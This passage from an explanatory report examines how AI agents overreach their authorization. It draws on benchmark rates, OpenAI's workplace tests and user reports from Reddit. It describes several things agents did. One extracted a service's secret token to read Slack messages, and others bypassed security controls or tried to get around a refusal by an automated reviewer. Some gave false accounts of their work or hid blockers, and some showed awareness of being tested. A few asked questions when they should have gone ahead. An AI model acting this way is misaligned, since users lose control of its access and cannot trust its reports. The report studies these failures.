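| Tried to get around a refusal by an automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |

The rate in the first row is far lower than those in the researchers' tests. GPT-5.6 Sol overreached in 14.0% of AuthorizationBench episodes in OpenHands, about a hundred times its rate of severe flags here. But AuthorizationBench counts any listed overreach in tasks that invite it, while OpenAI counts only severe acts in ordinary work. Even at 0.135%, 10,000 such tasks a day would produce 13 or 14 severe flags.

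One of Astra's severe cases closely resembles the nightly report. A user asked the model to investigate duplicate notifications. It looked through the settings of a running service, found a secret token, and used it to read Slack messages as that service. The user had not given explicit permission to extract the token. Flags for searching for credentials were more frequent with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, though most other kinds were rarer.

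Instructions again had a large effect in the workplace tests, where the approval policy alone more than halved GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended outcomes. The difference between the two models under identical instructions was even larger, so it must have another source. OpenAI reports changes throughout Astra's training, including penalties for cheating and unauthorized actions. The difference is consistent with Shen's finding that such penalties reduce violations, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of the penalties from that of the other changes.

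Test awareness may also explain some of the improvement. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. That makes test awareness a less likely explanation for the drop, although a model's reasoning may not reveal it.

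OpenAI's newest models as of early December 2026 are GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. OpenAI's November announcement says they score about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and take fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this problem, which it calls blocker deception. If an agent overreaches less but doesn't report what went wrong, users may still approve work that doesn't deserve it.

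### What users report

Company simulations leave out most of the people who use agents. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They had an AI model pick out passages in which users described an agent handling a task in a way they did not expect. The model identified 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts.

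| Reported failure | Number | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Kept running without progress | 1,017 | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Gave a false account of its actions | 679 | 10.3% |
| Acted outside the scope of the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Bypassed a security control | 88 | 1.3% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 81 | 1.2% |

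These are shares of the failures people wrote about, so the 7.5% doesn't mean that agents exceed their scope in 7.5% of tasks. Users complained about scope expansion six times as often as about needless questions, but that ratio is also a poor guide to how often agents do each, because people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about an unnecessary question.

Mittal and colleagues showed descriptions of the failures to 73 experienced users and asked whether they had encountered them. How often a failure appeared on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many people had experienced it (a rank correlation of 0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). What users recalled unprompted was also a poor guide to what they had experienced. Of the people asked about excessive flattery or apology, 81% had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it when asked at the start to describe a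 failure.

Participants also reported more experience of failures they considered easy to notice. Of the 17, 15 had known an agent to agree with them against the evidence, which users can see on the screen. Only 5 had known one to bypass a security control, which users may never see. Participants also thought the most severe failures were the hardest to notice, which is a problem for anyone who relies on users to report them.

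The false accounts in the table have a similar limit, because the table includes only those that users eventually discovered. In one paraphrased post, an agent reported updating 15 files, and the user later found that one had not changed. A rating given before that discovery would have reflected the agent's false report.

### Overreach without a complaint

Sources that depend on complaints miss the episodes that matter most here. A user won't post a complaint after reading about the administrator's login in the nightly report and being content with it, or without ever learning about the login.

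This selection also affects other kinds of evidence. OpenAI has described using reasoning models to find misbehaviour in real conversations by looking for signs that an interaction did not benefit the user. These models can detect subtle reactions, even from users who don't realize anything is wrong, but a user who is pleased with the result may give no such sign.

In September 2026 OpenAI also began publishing reports of its models' misbehaviour, releasing six with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. They cover behaviour the company considered unexpected or concerning, so they too are a selected sample. AuthorizationBench inherits some of this bias. Its judge applies the same list of forbidden actions whether or not a user would mind, but Zhang and colleagues drew the 44 original cases from public sources, and they acknowledge that the cases may reflect which failures people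 document and share.

Complaints can fall even as overreach rises. Suppose, as an invented example, that agents overreach in 1,000 of 100,000 episodes, and that users complain about 100 of them. The company then trains the agents on user approval. Overreach that annoys users falls from 100 episodes to 50, but overreach that pleases them or escapes their notice doubles from 900 to 1,800. A company that tracked only complaints would record an improvement, although total overreach had risen from 1,000 episodes to 1,850.

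### Why the figures don't identify a cause

Current agents clearly overreach. Every combination of model and framework tested in AuthorizationBench and SNARE did so, and OpenAI found severe cases when its own staff used agents for ordinary work. The cause is much less clear, because almost all the figures come from finished models whose training differed in many unpublished ways.

Comparing models would help if companies disclosed how much each model had learned from user reactions. The four models in AuthorizationBench come from four developers, and their average rates of overreach ranged from 15.4% to 23.7%. Outsiders can't tell whether the models that overreached more had also learned more from approval. They might have learned to overreach from automatic checks on finished work, which sharply raised violations in Shen's experiments without any user approval. Or they might have kept a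 habit of assuming unstated permissions that they picked up from the human writing they were first trained on.

The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra suggests that a developer can greatly reduce overreach, and penalties in training may be part of the reason. But a penalty discourages a habit regardless of where it came from, so even if the penalties worked, that wouldn't show whether satisfied users had taught the earlier model to overreach.
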